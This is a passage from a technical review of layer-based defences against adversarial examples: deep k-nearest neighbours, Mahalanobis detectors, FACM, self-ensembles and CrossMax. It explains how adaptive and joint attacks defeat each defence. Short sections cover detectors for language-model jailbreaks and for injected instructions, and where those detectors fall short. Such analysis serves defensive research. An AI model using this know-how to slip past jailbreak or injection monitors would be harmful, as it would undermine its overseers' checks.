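The correction worked well only against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest successful perturbation. In this setting, the wrong class scores only slightly higher than the right one at the output, so many neighbours in earlier layers can still have the right label. The basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD, keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, and the correction failed against it on more than 80% of images. Most attacked images received a credibility below 0.5, so the defence was more promising for detecting attacks than for correcting them. On clean images, its accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of the network's.

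Papernot and McDaniel also tried an adaptive attack. They used the method of Sabour and colleagues to make an image's first-layer activations resemble those of an image from another class, expecting the later layers' activations to become similar too. The attack succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST images and 70.0% of SVHN images, with perturbations limited to 0.3 and 0.1 of the brightness range, respectively. They argued that the successful images had become ambiguous to people too, or even showed the wrong digit.

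However, this attack was harder than it needed to be, because it tried to copy the early activations, which Sabour and colleagues had found to be the hardest to copy. An attacker only has to change the input so that many of its neighbours have different labels.

Sitawarin and Wagner designed an attack around this weaker requirement. The neighbour count changes in jumps and gives no useful gradient, so they replaced it with a smooth approximation. They chose m nearby training images x_i from one wrong class and minimized

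Σ_i Σ_λ σ( ‖f_λ(x_i) − f_λ(x + δ)‖ − η_λ )

where η_λ is a typical distance to the k-th neighbour at layer λ. The sigmoid σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so the sum falls as the altered image moves within neighbour distance of the chosen images. Since it covers all layers, this is a joint attack.

On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.2, the attack reduced accuracy from 98.8% to 17.4%, while Papernot and McDaniel's adaptive attack reduced it only to 88.9%. In Sitawarin and Wagner's illustrated example, most of the first layer's neighbours still had the right label after the attack, but almost all of the last layer's had the wrong one. The layers still disagreed, but the wrong class had enough neighbours overall to be predicted.

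Rejecting inputs with credibility below 0.1 caught 72% of the successful attacks at a budget of 0.2 and 57% at 0.3, although the attack was not designed to raise credibility. But the same threshold reduced accuracy on clean images to 91.2%, so it must have rejected at least 7.7% of them. If one input in 1,000 were an attack, fewer than 1% of the rejected inputs would be attacks.

The way the method computes credibility can lead to a high false alarm rate. If clean inputs resemble the calibration images, a threshold of 0.1 can reject up to about 10% of the clean inputs, and a threshold of 0.01 up to about 1%. Lowering the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. The size of the calibration set also limits how low the threshold can go. With 750 images, credibility can change only in steps of 0.13%, too coarse to set a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

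A year later, Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, improved the attack by updating the chosen training images as the search progressed. It fooled deep k-nearest neighbours on all 100 MNIST images they tested. The perturbations had an average Euclidean length of 1.75, compared with 1.40 for an ordinary network and 2.83 for an adversarially trained one. The defence therefore increased the average perturbation by about 25%, while adversarial training roughly doubled it. Applying deep k-nearest neighbours to an adversarially trained network gave 2.46, no better than adversarial training alone, though the attacks on the networks without deep k-nearest neighbours used a different algorithm.

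When Sitawarin and Wagner also required a credibility of at least 0.275, the average length of the perturbations rose to 3.39. These perturbations were clearly visible and contained features of the wrong digit. Sitawarin and Wagner conclude that credibility may be a good filter for this kind of attack on MNIST, but that a better attack could overturn this result. The defence therefore worked better for detecting attacks than for correcting answers, at least on simple images of digits.

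### Distance from the class averages

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) introduced a detector that summarizes the training images instead of searching through them. At each layer l, the detector averages the activations over all positions in the image to get a feature vector f_l(x). It then computes the mean μ_(l,c) of these vectors for each class c, and one covariance matrix Σ_l that describes how they vary around their class means.

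The score of an input at layer l is based on its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

M_l(x) = max over c of −(f_l(x) − μ_(l,c))ᵀ Σ_l⁻¹ (f_l(x) − μ_(l,c))

This distance accounts for the normal variation of each feature. If one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and another has a standard deviation of 10, and the two vary independently, a deviation of 5 adds 25 to the squared distance for the first feature but only 0.25 for the second. A score close to zero means the input looks typical of some class.

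Before computing the final score, the detector changes the image slightly in the direction that raises M_l. This tends to separate normal and abnormal inputs further. It then combines the layers as

M(x) = Σ_l a_l M_l(x)

and raises an alarm if M(x) is too low. Lee and colleagues learned the weights a_l from examples of clean and attacked images. Scores from earlier layers often detected attacks by DeepFool, which looks for a small perturbation that crosses the decision boundary, better than scores from the final features did.

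The detector uses many layers but doesn't check whether they agree. Each layer's score uses whichever class mean is closest at that layer. An image whose activations are typical of a dog in the middle layers and of a car in the last ones could therefore look normal at every layer. The detector would catch it only if the attack also made the activations unusual for every class.

Lee and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random clean image gets a higher score than a random attacked one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The table shows their results for a 34-layer ResNet. The first number in each cell is for weights learned from the same kind of attack as the one being detected, and the second is for weights learned only from the fast gradient sign method.

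| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 99.6 / 98.9 | 96.9 / 96.4 | 97.2 / 95.4 |
| DeepFool | 91.6 / 78.1 | 85.3 / 82.0 | 95.7 / 72.2 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 95.8 / 93.9 | 91.8 / 91.0 | 92.2 / 86.7 |

The detector generalized well to the basic iterative method but much less reliably to DeepFool. On SVHN, its AUROC against DeepFool was more than 23 percentage points lower when it was trained on a different attack.

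The paper's introduction says that 95.8% of Carlini–Wagner attacks are caught with 5% false alarms, but its results list the same figure as an AUROC, which is not a detection rate. If the scores of clean and attacked images followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 95.8% would mean catching about 79% of attacks with 5% false alarms, or 55% with 1%. At the 1% false-alarm rate, if one input in 1,000 were an attack, only about 5% of alarms would be real.

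These were standard attacks on the classifier, so the results apply only to attackers who ignore the detector. The detector adjusts each image using the gradient that makes it look more typical, and an attacker could use the same gradient to keep the score high while changing the label. This gradient might conflict with the one that changes the label, as Yun and colleagues found for their measure of mismatch between layers, but only a direct test can show how much protection that provides.

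*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes a newer detector for language models that does take the relationship between layers into account. The detector flags jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model give answers that its developers trained it to refuse. It fits a mean and covariance to features of legitimate prompts, both harmless and harmful, and flags any prompt whose Mahalanobis distance from the mean is too large. The features are strongly correlated across layers, and this distance accounts for those correlations.

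Suppose that features from two layers each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9 on legitimate prompts. A prompt with values of 1.5 and 1.5 has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.5 from the mean, while a prompt with values of 1.5 and −1.5 has a distance of 6.7, although neither value is unusual on its own. A detector that scored each layer separately and added the results would treat the two prompts alike.

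Estimating so many correlations from a limited number of prompts is error-prone. *Revisiting JBShield* therefore uses Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which pulls the estimated covariance towards a simpler one so that its inverse stays stable.

The distance clearly separated legitimate prompts from adversarial prompts created for the study, and the detector also worked well on other types of jailbreak. The results for the other types are better evidence, because the separation on the study's own prompts was the reason for building the detector. But they don't show how often the detector would raise false alarms with a service's ordinary users, whose prompts may be more varied than the legitimate prompts used to fit it.

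### Correcting the output with FACM

FACM, a 2022 defence by Yang and colleagues, uses heads on intermediate layers to correct the network's answer. It is based on the theoretical proposition that an attack affects the intermediate layers less than the last one.

Their proof uses the set V_i of all images that the first i heads label in a particular way. V_(i+1) also requires a particular label from the next head, so it lies inside V_i. An attacked image that the output gets wrong is no longer in the smallest set, V_n, but it may still be in a larger one, where an earlier head labels it correctly.

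This proves only that an earlier head may be right. The argument also doesn't depend on depth, because any list of conditions produces nested sets like these. If the list started with the output and ended with the first layer, the same reasoning would show that the output may still be right under an attack that fools the first head.

Yang and colleagues get from "may" to "will" by assuming that the altered image stays as close as possible to the original. This is reasonable for attacks that look for the smallest successful perturbation, but PGD can use the whole perturbation budget. They also assume that the attack targets the output. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked an intermediate probe directly, its accuracy fell to zero. The proposition therefore describes many attacks on the output reasonably well, but it is not a general property of networks.

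FACM has three parts:

- Each correction head takes the class scores from the output and from one intermediate head, and produces new scores.
- Each autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds its input, reconstructs the image with the help of the intermediate heads' scores. The original network then classifies the result.
- A decision module takes all the intermediate heads' scores and estimates which of the corrections to trust.

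FACM then draws τ of the corrections at random, favouring the ones with higher estimated reliability, and averages their scores:

F(x) = (1/τ) Σ c_i(x)

where c_i(x) is the output of the i-th correction drawn. The original classifier is also one of the candidates.

Yang and colleagues tested this against attackers who knew only the original network and attackers who also knew FACM. The table gives the percentage of attacked CIFAR-10 images that an ordinary network classified correctly. All the attacks search for small perturbations.

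| Attack | No defence | FACM, attacker unaware | FACM, attacker aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 4.0 | 77.6 | 13.4 |
| Carlini–Wagner, Euclidean length | 9.6 | 34.7 | 18.6 |
| Carlini–Wagner, largest change | 0.0 | 51.1 | 23.8 |

FACM lost most of its benefit when the attacker knew about it, especially against DeepFool. It also lowered accuracy on clean images from 94.4% to 91.9% and roughly tripled the time needed to classify an image.

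Results on adversarially trained networks support the suspicion that the correction depends on small perturbations. Yang and colleagues added a faster version of FACM, without the autoencoders, to networks trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, accuracy barely changed on CIFAR-10 (47.2% to 47.1%) and CIFAR-100 (21.7% to 22.0%), but it rose from 27.7% to 52.9% on MNIST.

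The same CIFAR-10 network improved from 34.4% to 72.6% under Square Attack alone, with a larger budget of 0.05 of the brightness range. Square Attack decides what to try next by comparing the network's scores for slightly different images. Here FACM used one randomly drawn correction for each answer, so a score could change because of the draw rather than the image. Yang and colleagues partly credit this randomness for the improvement. The randomness makes the attacker's search harder, but that isn't evidence that the intermediate heads recovered the right class.

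In a separate, more direct test where the attacker knew about the defence, FACM's correction heads corrected the output only on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The autoencoder-based corrections still helped on all three datasets, so much of FACM's remaining protection on the ordinary CIFAR networks may have come from rebuilding the image and from the random draw.

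## Combining the layers' predictions into one answer

FACM trains extra modules to select which corrections to use. A simpler kind of classifier, called a self-ensemble, applies a fixed rule to combine the predictions of several layer heads of one network. The most familiar rule is a majority vote.

Take seven heads that are each wrong on 30% of attacked images. If they fail independently, the probability that at least four of them are wrong is

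Σ C(7, j) · 0.3^j · 0.7^(7−j), summed over j = 4 to 7, ≈ 0.126

The majority is therefore wrong about 13% of the time, less than half as often as a single head. With 21 such heads, it is wrong 2.6% of the time. When there are more than two classes, the vote can be even more accurate, because the wrong heads may split their votes among several classes.

### How much depends on independence

Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, proved two general limits on how often such a vote fails. They studied groups of models that perform about equally well on the same task, mostly small decision trees. Both theorems assume an odd number of models, k, each of them wrong on at most a share p of attacked inputs, with p below one half. If the failures are independent, then

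P(majority wrong) ≤ (2√(p(1−p)))^k

The expression in brackets is less than 1, so the limit shrinks exponentially as the group grows. For p = 0.3, the limit is 54% with seven models and 1% with 53. Fort and Lakshminarayanan take predictions from about that many points in the ResNet152.

The second theorem allows the failures to be correlated, as long as no pair has a correlation above ρ:

P(majority wrong) ≤ V / (V + k(½ − p)²), where V = p(1−p)(1 + (k−1)ρ)

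Here ρ describes how often two models are wrong on the same inputs, unlike the correlation between gradients, which determines how difficult a joint attack is. The table gives the second limit, in percent, for models that are each wrong 30% of the time.

| Number of models | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 43 | 55 | 68 | 75 |
| 53 | 9 | 38 | 62 | 73 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 34 | 61 | 72 |

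Hsu and colleagues conclude that a vote among sufficiently decorrelated models is robust, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that voting helps when each model is wrong 30% of the time and the correlation between models is just 0.1. In that case, the theorem's upper bound on the vote's error rate never falls below 34%, however many models vote.

These are upper limits, and the true error may be much lower. If seven heads are each wrong on 30% of images, the error of their majority vote depends on how often they fail on the same images. They cast 2.1 wrong votes per image on average, and a wrong majority takes four. The vote is always right if no more than three heads ever fail on the same image. But if the failures always come in groups of exactly four that agree on the same wrong class, the vote is wrong on 2.1/4 = 52.5% of images, far more often than any single head.

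An attacker who knows about the vote will look for perturbations of the second kind. The theorems cover this attacker because they allow any perturbation, but p and ρ must describe the failures under that attack. Values measured under an attack on the last layer aren't enough. If a joint attack makes each of the seven heads wrong 70% of the time, p is above one half and neither theorem applies. Independence between the heads would then increase the error, making the majority wrong 87% of the time.

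Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could target several models at once, but they argue that this takes a lot of computation and that a perturbation that fools many diverse models may not exist. The argument about computation applies poorly to a self-ensemble, because its heads share one network and a single backward pass gives the gradient of their combined loss.

They also show that one model can withstand an attack on another only if the two disagree on some of the attacked inputs. The error rates of two models on attacked inputs can't differ by more than the share of those inputs on which the models disagree. If an attack fools a network's output on every image, a head that disagrees with the output on 60% of them can be right on at most 60%. It may be right on fewer, because it can choose a different wrong class.

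*SHIELD-IDS* (2026), a system for detecting network intrusions, is designed to make its classifiers fail independently. It takes a majority vote among six classifiers of different types, on the grounds that perturbations designed for a gradient-based model are poorly suited to decision trees. According to the paper, an attacker must fool four of the six, although fooling three would produce a tie. The heads of a self-ensemble have much more in common than these classifiers do. In the ResNet152, they are all linear maps trained on the same images and attached to the same network.

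### Guarantees that do not need independence

A vote is certain to be right if more than half of its members individually keep the right label under every allowed change to the input. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves this for committees of language models, however strongly the members' failures are correlated.

*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2026) turns the same counting argument into a safe perturbation size. It describes a detector for malicious instructions hidden in text that a language model reads. Several layers each vote on whether to raise an alarm, and the detector raises one if at least Γ of them vote for it. If R_i is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes layer i's vote, then

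R_ensemble = the Γ-th smallest of the R_i

A perturbation below this size can change at most Γ − 1 votes. In the detector, the perturbations are changes to the layers' activations, but the argument also works for changes to an image. Suppose the smallest perturbations that fool each of seven heads are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 6 out of 255. A wrong majority needs four wrong heads, so no perturbation smaller than 2/255 can produce one.

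The attacker may need considerably more than 2/255, because the perturbations that fool the four weakest heads may all be different. If four heads are equally sensitive and their gradients are unrelated, fooling all four takes a perturbation twice as large as fooling one does.

This guarantee is not useful for the ResNet152 at 8/255, because direct attacks at that budget reduced the accuracy of every targeted probe to zero. None of those probes is robust by itself, so any protection from combining them must come from the difficulty of finding one perturbation that fools enough of them at once.

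### Why one head can sway an average

A vote ignores how confident each head is. Averaging the heads' logits, the usual alternative, accounts for confidence but gives a single head too much influence. The margin of the averaged prediction is the average of the heads' margins, so an attacker only has to make their sum negative. If eight heads each score the right class 2 above a wrong one, and a ninth scores that wrong class 17 above the right one, the averaged prediction is wrong. The network doesn't cap logits, so a head can produce a margin that large. Fort and Lakshminarayanan point out that the attacker can therefore concentrate on one head. Taking each class's highest score across the heads would be even worse, because one extreme score would decide the outcome.

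Statisticians usually guard against outliers by using a median instead of a mean. *Median Temporal Ensembling* (2026) does this for robots that combine several successive predictions of the same movement. One corrupted prediction can shift a mean by any amount, but a median stays within the range of the uncorrupted predictions if fewer than half of the predictions are corrupted.

Taking the median score for each class can still let an attacker change the answer, even when every median lies within the range of the uncorrupted scores. For example, three heads might score "dog" and "car" as (3, 2), (10, 9) and (0, 20), where the attacker controls only the third. The median score is 3 for "dog" and 9 for "car", so the answer is "car", although both uncorrupted heads prefer "dog". This happens because the "dog" median comes from the first head and the "car" median comes from the second, which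 gives both classes higher scores.

### CrossMax, step by step

Fort and Lakshminarayanan designed CrossMax to keep any single head or class from dominating. Let Z_ic be the logit that head i gives to class c. The rule has three steps:

- **Step A:** From each head's scores, subtract that head's highest score. Every head's favourite class now has a score of 0.
- **Step B:** From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any head gives to that class. Every class now has a best score of 0.
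- **Selection:** For each class, take the k-th highest score across the heads. The class with the largest result is the answer.

Step A removes differences in the heads' overall levels. Adding 100 to all of a head's logits doesn't change that head's prediction, but it could change a comparison between heads. In the example with three heads, Step A gives (0, −1), (0, −1) and (−20, 0). The medians are now 0 for "dog" and −1 for "car", so the answer is "dog".

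Step B is meant to make a class win by scoring well with many heads rather than extremely well with one.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan take the median as the last step in combining separate models that should be equally good. For a self-ensemble, whose early heads are less accurate than its late ones, they instead take the k-th highest score, and their released code sets k to 3.

Here is the calculation for four heads and the classes dog, car and cat, in that order. The image shows a dog, and the attacker has made the last head predict car with very high confidence.

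| Head | Logits | After step A | After step B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (2, 1, 1) | (0, −1, −1) | (0, −1, 0) |
| Second | (4, 1, 2) | (0, −3, −2) | (0, −3, −1) |
| Third | (5, 2, 1) | (0, −3, −4) | (0, −3, −3) |
| Last | (1, 20, 0) | (−19, 0, −20) | (−19, 0, −19) |

The average logits are (3, 6, 1), so the mean gives "car". The third-highest scores after step B are (0, −3, −3), so CrossMax gives "dog". Raising the last head's score for "car" from 20 to 200 would not change CrossMax's answer, because the third-highest score for "car" comes from another head.

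Now suppose the attacker fools two heads, each less severely, so that the third outputs (1, 3, 0) and the last outputs (1, 6, 0). Step A turns these into (−2, 0, −3) and (−5, 0, −6). After step B, the third-highest scores are (−2, −1, −2), so CrossMax chooses "car". A joint attack is designed to produce moderate errors like these, which together defeat the rule even though it withstood a single extreme error.

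### The auction analogy

The idea for CrossMax came from Vickrey auctions, in which bidders submit sealed bids and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid affects whether they win but not the price they pay, so they have no reason to bid more or less than the item is worth to them.

In CrossMax, the heads correspond to bidders and their scores to bids. One head's inflated score for a class can't set that class's final score, because the rule takes the k-th highest score. The analogy depends on the bidders acting separately, but one perturbation changes all the heads' scores at once, which is closer to an auction in which the bidders collude.

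Fort and Lakshminarayanan also expected CrossMax to help by shifting the attacker's target. As the attacker raises the score for a wrong class, a different head may become the one with the k-th highest score. At any moment, a class's final score depends on only a couple of heads, and the gradient carries no information about the rest. This makes adversarial perturbations harder to find but doesn't necessarily remove them. Zhang and colleagues later found that CrossMax does cause gradient masking.

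### What the choice of k changes

After step B, no score is above 0. If at least k heads rank a class first, that class has at least k scores of exactly 0, so its final score is 0 too.

As long as k heads still give the right answer, no wrong class can score higher than the right one. With seven heads and k = 3, an attacker has to fool at least five heads to make a wrong class score higher, compared with four under a majority vote. A small k therefore suits a self-ensemble, where several heads may be unreliable.

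However, a wrong class can tie with the right one. If three of the seven heads rank "car" first and three or four rank "dog" first, both classes score 0, and the program has to choose arbitrarily, for instance by their order in the class list. Three inaccurate early heads that make the same mistake could also cause such a tie on a clean image. These ties can't occur when k is more than half the number of heads, as in the example with four heads and k = 3, because two classes can't both come first in more than half the heads.

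Small changes to k seem to matter little. The difference between k = 2 and k = 3 is about 1% to 2%, according to the notes to *self ensembling resnet152*, a public reproduction of Fort and Lakshminarayanan's model.

### Ten separate models

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the rule without layer heads by combining ten separate ResNet18 networks. They fine-tuned each network on CIFAR-10, starting from weights trained on ImageNet. They then attacked the combined prediction with the two PGD-based attacks from AutoAttack.

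At every budget, combining the models by mean or median was more robust than using one model, but accuracy still fell to about 0% at 8/255. CrossMax kept accuracy above zero up to 10/255. Fort and Lakshminarayanan report a 17-fold gain on CIFAR-10, but they give the budget as 6/255 in one place and 8/255 in another. Such a ratio is hard to interpret when the accuracy in the denominator is close to zero.

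Their test of the separate steps is more informative. It used a budget of 4/255 and the median as the last step.

| Steps before the median | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| A only | 4% |
| B only | 0% |
| A, then B | 22% |
| B, then A | 0% |

The benefit appears only when step A is applied before step B. The worked example suggests why. If step B comes first, or step A is missing, "cat" wins on third-highest score, although no head ranked it first. Its logits are low but similar across the four heads (1, 2, 1 and 0), so they are all close to the class's own best score. Step B rewards this consistency, and nothing penalizes "cat" for being consistently unlikely unless step A has first measured each class against the head's top-scoring class.

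Step A alone made no difference, perhaps because ten networks with the same design and training already give scores at similar levels. Even the best version got 78% of images wrong at half the standard budget, so combining ten fragile models with CrossMax did not produce a robust classifier.

A second test used a self-ensemble for CIFAR-100 with adversarial training and multi-resolution inputs, which are stacks of noisy copies of the image at different resolutions. With k = 2, accuracy under attack was 57.8% with both steps and 46.9% with neither. As with the ten models, it was close to zero when step B came first or was used alone.

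The same test included versions that took the mean in the last step, and their results show how noisy the measurements are. Step A subtracts the same amount from all of a head's scores, so it can't change which class has the highest mean, or any probability calculated from the means. Yet measured accuracy was 40.6% without step A and 48.4% with it. This gap of almost eight percentage points is presumably due to randomness in the model and the attack. CrossMax's 11-point advantage over the plain second-highest score is not much larger, but the collapse in accuracy when step B comes first is far too large to be noise.

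### A self-ensemble with no other defence

Fort and Lakshminarayanan ran the closest test of layer decorrelation as a defence. They attacked self-ensembles of an ordinary ResNet152 and ViT-B/16, without adversarial training or altered inputs. The ensembles kept some accuracy at a perturbation size of 5/255 when CrossMax combined the layers' predictions, but averaging the logits instead made accuracy fall to zero at around 3/255, about the same as for the last layer alone.

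The result for the mean shows that having many heads is not enough, because an attacker who targets the average can succeed by making a few heads confidently wrong.

CrossMax increased the budget needed to eliminate all accuracy by a factor of at least about 1.7. The linear calculation for joint attacks gives that factor for three unrelated groups of heads, which happens to match the early, middle and late split in the layer experiments. The match is loose, and it is hard to infer anything about the heads' gradients from this ratio, because CrossMax doesn't require the attacker to fool every head and the attack may have missed perturbations that a better search would have found.

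"Some accuracy" at 5/255 is far below the 62% or more that the complete defence appeared to have at 8/255, so most of that figure must have come from the defence's other parts or from how they interacted with CrossMax. Jabary also built ensembles from the intermediate layers of ResNets, adding noise during training. The approach showed promise, but Jabary concluded that robustness without adversarial training, and without added drawbacks, had still not been achieved.

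### Other ways to limit an outlier

Averaging probabilities instead of logits already limits how much one head can influence the result. A probability can't exceed 1, so one head out of four can add at most 0.25 to a class's average, however large its logits are.

The geometric median goes further. Each head's probabilities form a point in space, and the geometric median is the point q with the smallest total distance to all of them:

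q = the point that minimizes Σ ‖q − p_i‖₂

where p_i is the list of probabilities from head i. An ordinary mean minimizes the sum of squared distances, which gives a remote point much more influence. The table applies these rules to the four-head examples, with the scores for dog, car and cat in brackets.

| Rule | One head very wrong | Two heads moderately wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of logits | car (3, 6, 1) | car (2, 2.75, 0.75) |
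| Majority vote | dog (3 votes to 1) | tie (2 votes each) |
| Mean of probabilities | dog (0.59, 0.33, 0.09) | car (0.39, 0.52, 0.09) |
| Geometric median | dog (0.77, 0.12, 0.10) | car (0.11, 0.84, 0.04) |
| CrossMax, k = 3 | dog (0, −3, −3) | car (−2, −1, −2) |

When one of the four heads is very wrong, only the mean of the logits fails, and when two are, no rule recovers "dog". Simple examples like these therefore can't show that CrossMax is better than an average of probabilities. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's published results don't show this either, because they compare CrossMax with means of logits and plain medians.

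Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, tested the geometric median on five separately trained networks. Their defence uses randomized smoothing, which classifies many copies of an image with random noise added and returns the most common answer. If that answer is common enough, a theorem guarantees that no perturbation shorter than a radius R can change it:

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(P)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, P is a lower limit on the share of noisy copies that receive the answer, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and P = 97.7%, R is 0.5. This is a Euclidean length. On a CIFAR-10 image, it covers every perturbation that changes each value by up to about 2.3/255.

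Sadig and colleagues compared the geometric median with an average of probabilities weighted toward networks that did well on a validation set. They trained one group of networks with the same noise level and another with varied levels. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images classified correctly with a guarantee of at least the stated radius, for σ = 0.25.

| Networks and rule | R = 0 | R = 0.25 | R = 0.5 | R = 0.75 |
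|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 76 | 59 | 37 | 22 |
| Same noise, geometric median | 79 | 65 | 51 | 31 |
| Same noise, weighted average | 79 | 65 | 47 | 31 |
| Varied noise, geometric median | 72 | 58 | 45 | 33 |
| Varied noise, weighted average | 76 | 63 | 49 | 36 |

In Sadig and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, the geometric median does at least as well as the weighted average when the networks share a noise level, and the weighted average does at least as well when the levels vary. This holds at every radius and all three noise levels they report, so how the networks were trained seems to matter more than the radius. They conclude instead that the geometric median is better at small radii, where the networks are confident, and the weighted average at large ones.

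It is also unclear which rule they ran. They define the geometric median as above, but their discussion of computing requirements describes averaging the log probabilities. That is a geometric mean, which always picks the same class as the mean of the logits. In the first example, the class would be "car".

The guarantee holds against every attacker, including one who knows the whole defence, and no test could show the same for CrossMax. But the guarantee comes from the smoothing, which works with any combining rule, and not from the geometric median's resistance to outliers. Sadig and colleagues' separate attack test is weaker evidence because they attacked one network at a time and counted how often the attack succeeded across the ensemble. They did not test an attack on all the networks at once.

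Another option is to weight the members by their past performance. *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (2026) does this with a method derived from an extension of the Vickrey auction, which removes each member in turn and measures how much worse the group does on past cases without it. In a test with ten members, the combined prediction missed 9% of positive cases when every member gave its actual estimate and 65% when five always gave low estimates. A trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme predictions before averaging, missed 13% and 85% in the same two conditions.

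The weights helped because the bad members were always bad, so their past errors identified them. But a head of an attacked network can be accurate on every past image and still fail on the next one, because the attacker chooses the perturbation, and therefore which heads it fools, separately for each image.

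## The "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence and its re-evaluation

Layer heads combined with CrossMax kept some of an ordinary ResNet152's accuracy at a perturbation size of 5/255, which is smaller than the usual 8/255. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's full defence adds a third component, a network that classifies several noisy copies of an image at once. They reported that, without adversarial training, the full defence came close to the best published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and beat it on CIFAR-100. They presented the work at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop on adversarial machine learning, but other researchers had published an attack on the defence before the conference opened.

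### Four noisy copies of one image

The defence shrinks a 32 × 32 image to 16 × 16, 8 × 8 and 4 × 4 pixels, then enlarges each small copy to 32 × 32 again, which leaves it blurred. It stacks the blurred copies on the original as extra colour channels:

x̄ = [ x, U(D_16(x)), U(D_8(x)), U(D_4(x)) ]

Here D_r shrinks an image to r × r pixels and U enlarges it, so the network receives 12 values at each position instead of the usual 3. Each copy also gets random noise, a random shift of up to 3 pixels in each direction, and small random changes in contrast and colour, so the network can give different answers for the same image on different passes. Fort and Lakshminarayanan give the noise strength as 0.1 in one place and 0.2 in another, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

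Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea from human vision. The eye constantly makes small involuntary movements and sees sharply only near the centre of its field of view, so the brain receives a stream of shifted and blurred versions of an object. They hypothesize that this stream makes human vision more robust.

An attacker who wants to mislead the network through all four copies needs coarse patterns as well as fine ones, because fine patterns mostly average out in the blurred copies. Suppose each pixel of the 4 × 4 copy is the average of an 8 × 8 block of the original. If the attacker moves each of the block's 64 red values by 8/255, up or down at random, their average typically moves by only 1/255. To move the average by the full 8/255, the attacker has to change all 64 values in the same direction, which produces a coarse patch of colour.

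The random noise doesn't mask an attack, even though its strength of 0.2 is more than six times the perturbation budget. In the weighted-sum example with 3,072 inputs, the most damaging perturbation shifted the score by 96 times the average weight. If the weights are about equal in size, noise of strength 0.2 typically shifts the score by only 11 times that weight. The noise hinders the attacker mainly by changing the gradient on every pass.

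### Turning a pretrained network into the defence

Fort and Lakshminarayanan built their multi-resolution backbone from a ResNet152 trained on ImageNet. They replaced its first layer with one that accepts 12 channels and its last layer with one for the CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 classes, then trained the whole network on that dataset for a few epochs. To make a self-ensemble, they froze the backbone, fitted a linear head to each layer and combined the heads with CrossMax.

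The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Higher rates could give good accuracy on clean images, but only low rates also gave high accuracy under attack. Accuracy under attack peaked early in training and then fell.

They also used CrossMax to combine networks in two other ways. One version used copies of the backbone saved after each of the last three passes of a single training run, without intermediate heads. The other used three complete self-ensembles from separate runs.

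They tested all these versions with the form of AutoAttack for classifiers with random components, which runs two PGD-based attacks. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly by models without adversarial training, at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Each result under attack uses 128 images, except the last two CIFAR-100 results, which use 512.

| Classifier | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
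|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone alone | 89 | 41 | 66 | 25 |
| Three checkpoints of one backbone | 91 | 68 | 67 | 48 |
| One self-ensemble | 87 | 53 | 66 | 46 |
| Three self-ensembles | 90 | 72 | 68 | 48 |

Fort and Lakshminarayanan attribute roughly 40 percentage points of the CIFAR-10 result to the multi-resolution input, 10 to the intermediate heads and 20 to combining three self-ensembles. On CIFAR-100, they credit the input and the heads about equally.

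The ensemble of three checkpoints from the same run makes this breakdown doubtful, because it reaches 68% on CIFAR-10 without using any intermediate layer. Adding the layer heads to a group of three networks therefore gains about 4 percentage points on CIFAR-10, and it gains half a point on CIFAR-100. With 128 images, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points, so neither gain is distinguishable from zero. The self-ensembles also came from separate runs, which should have given them an advantage over the checkpoints.

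The checkpoints' gain is suspiciously large. Copies of a network saved one pass apart should have nearly the same weaknesses. By the linear calculation for joint attacks, if three members' gradients have a correlation of 0.9, fooling all three takes a perturbation only about 4% larger than fooling one. Yet accuracy under attack rose from 41% to 68%, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan call somewhat surprising. Either the checkpoints differed much more than expected, or CrossMax made the attacker's search harder without removing the weaknesses.

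Pretraining doesn't explain the results. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also trained a ResNet18 from scratch on CIFAR-10 and turned it into a self-ensemble. It scored 77% on clean images and 64% under attack, on a larger sample of 1,024. They trained it on blends of two images, and found that this helped robustness only in combination with the multi-resolution input.

"Ensemble everything everywhere" also reports results with light adversarial training, using only images altered by the fast gradient sign method. This raised the backbone's accuracy under attack to 47% on CIFAR-10 and 38% on CIFAR-100. One self-ensemble reached 68% and 48%, and three combined reached 78% and 51%.

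### Three columns of accuracy under attack

The published tables have three columns for accuracy under attack, and all the figures above come from the first. The other two are named after AutoAttack's two attacks and show lower accuracy in almost every case. The table compares the columns for three self-ensembles, along with the best published result that Fort and Lakshminarayanan cite.

| Version | Headline figure | Cross-entropy attack | Logit-ratio attack | Best published result |
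|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 71.9 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 73.7 |
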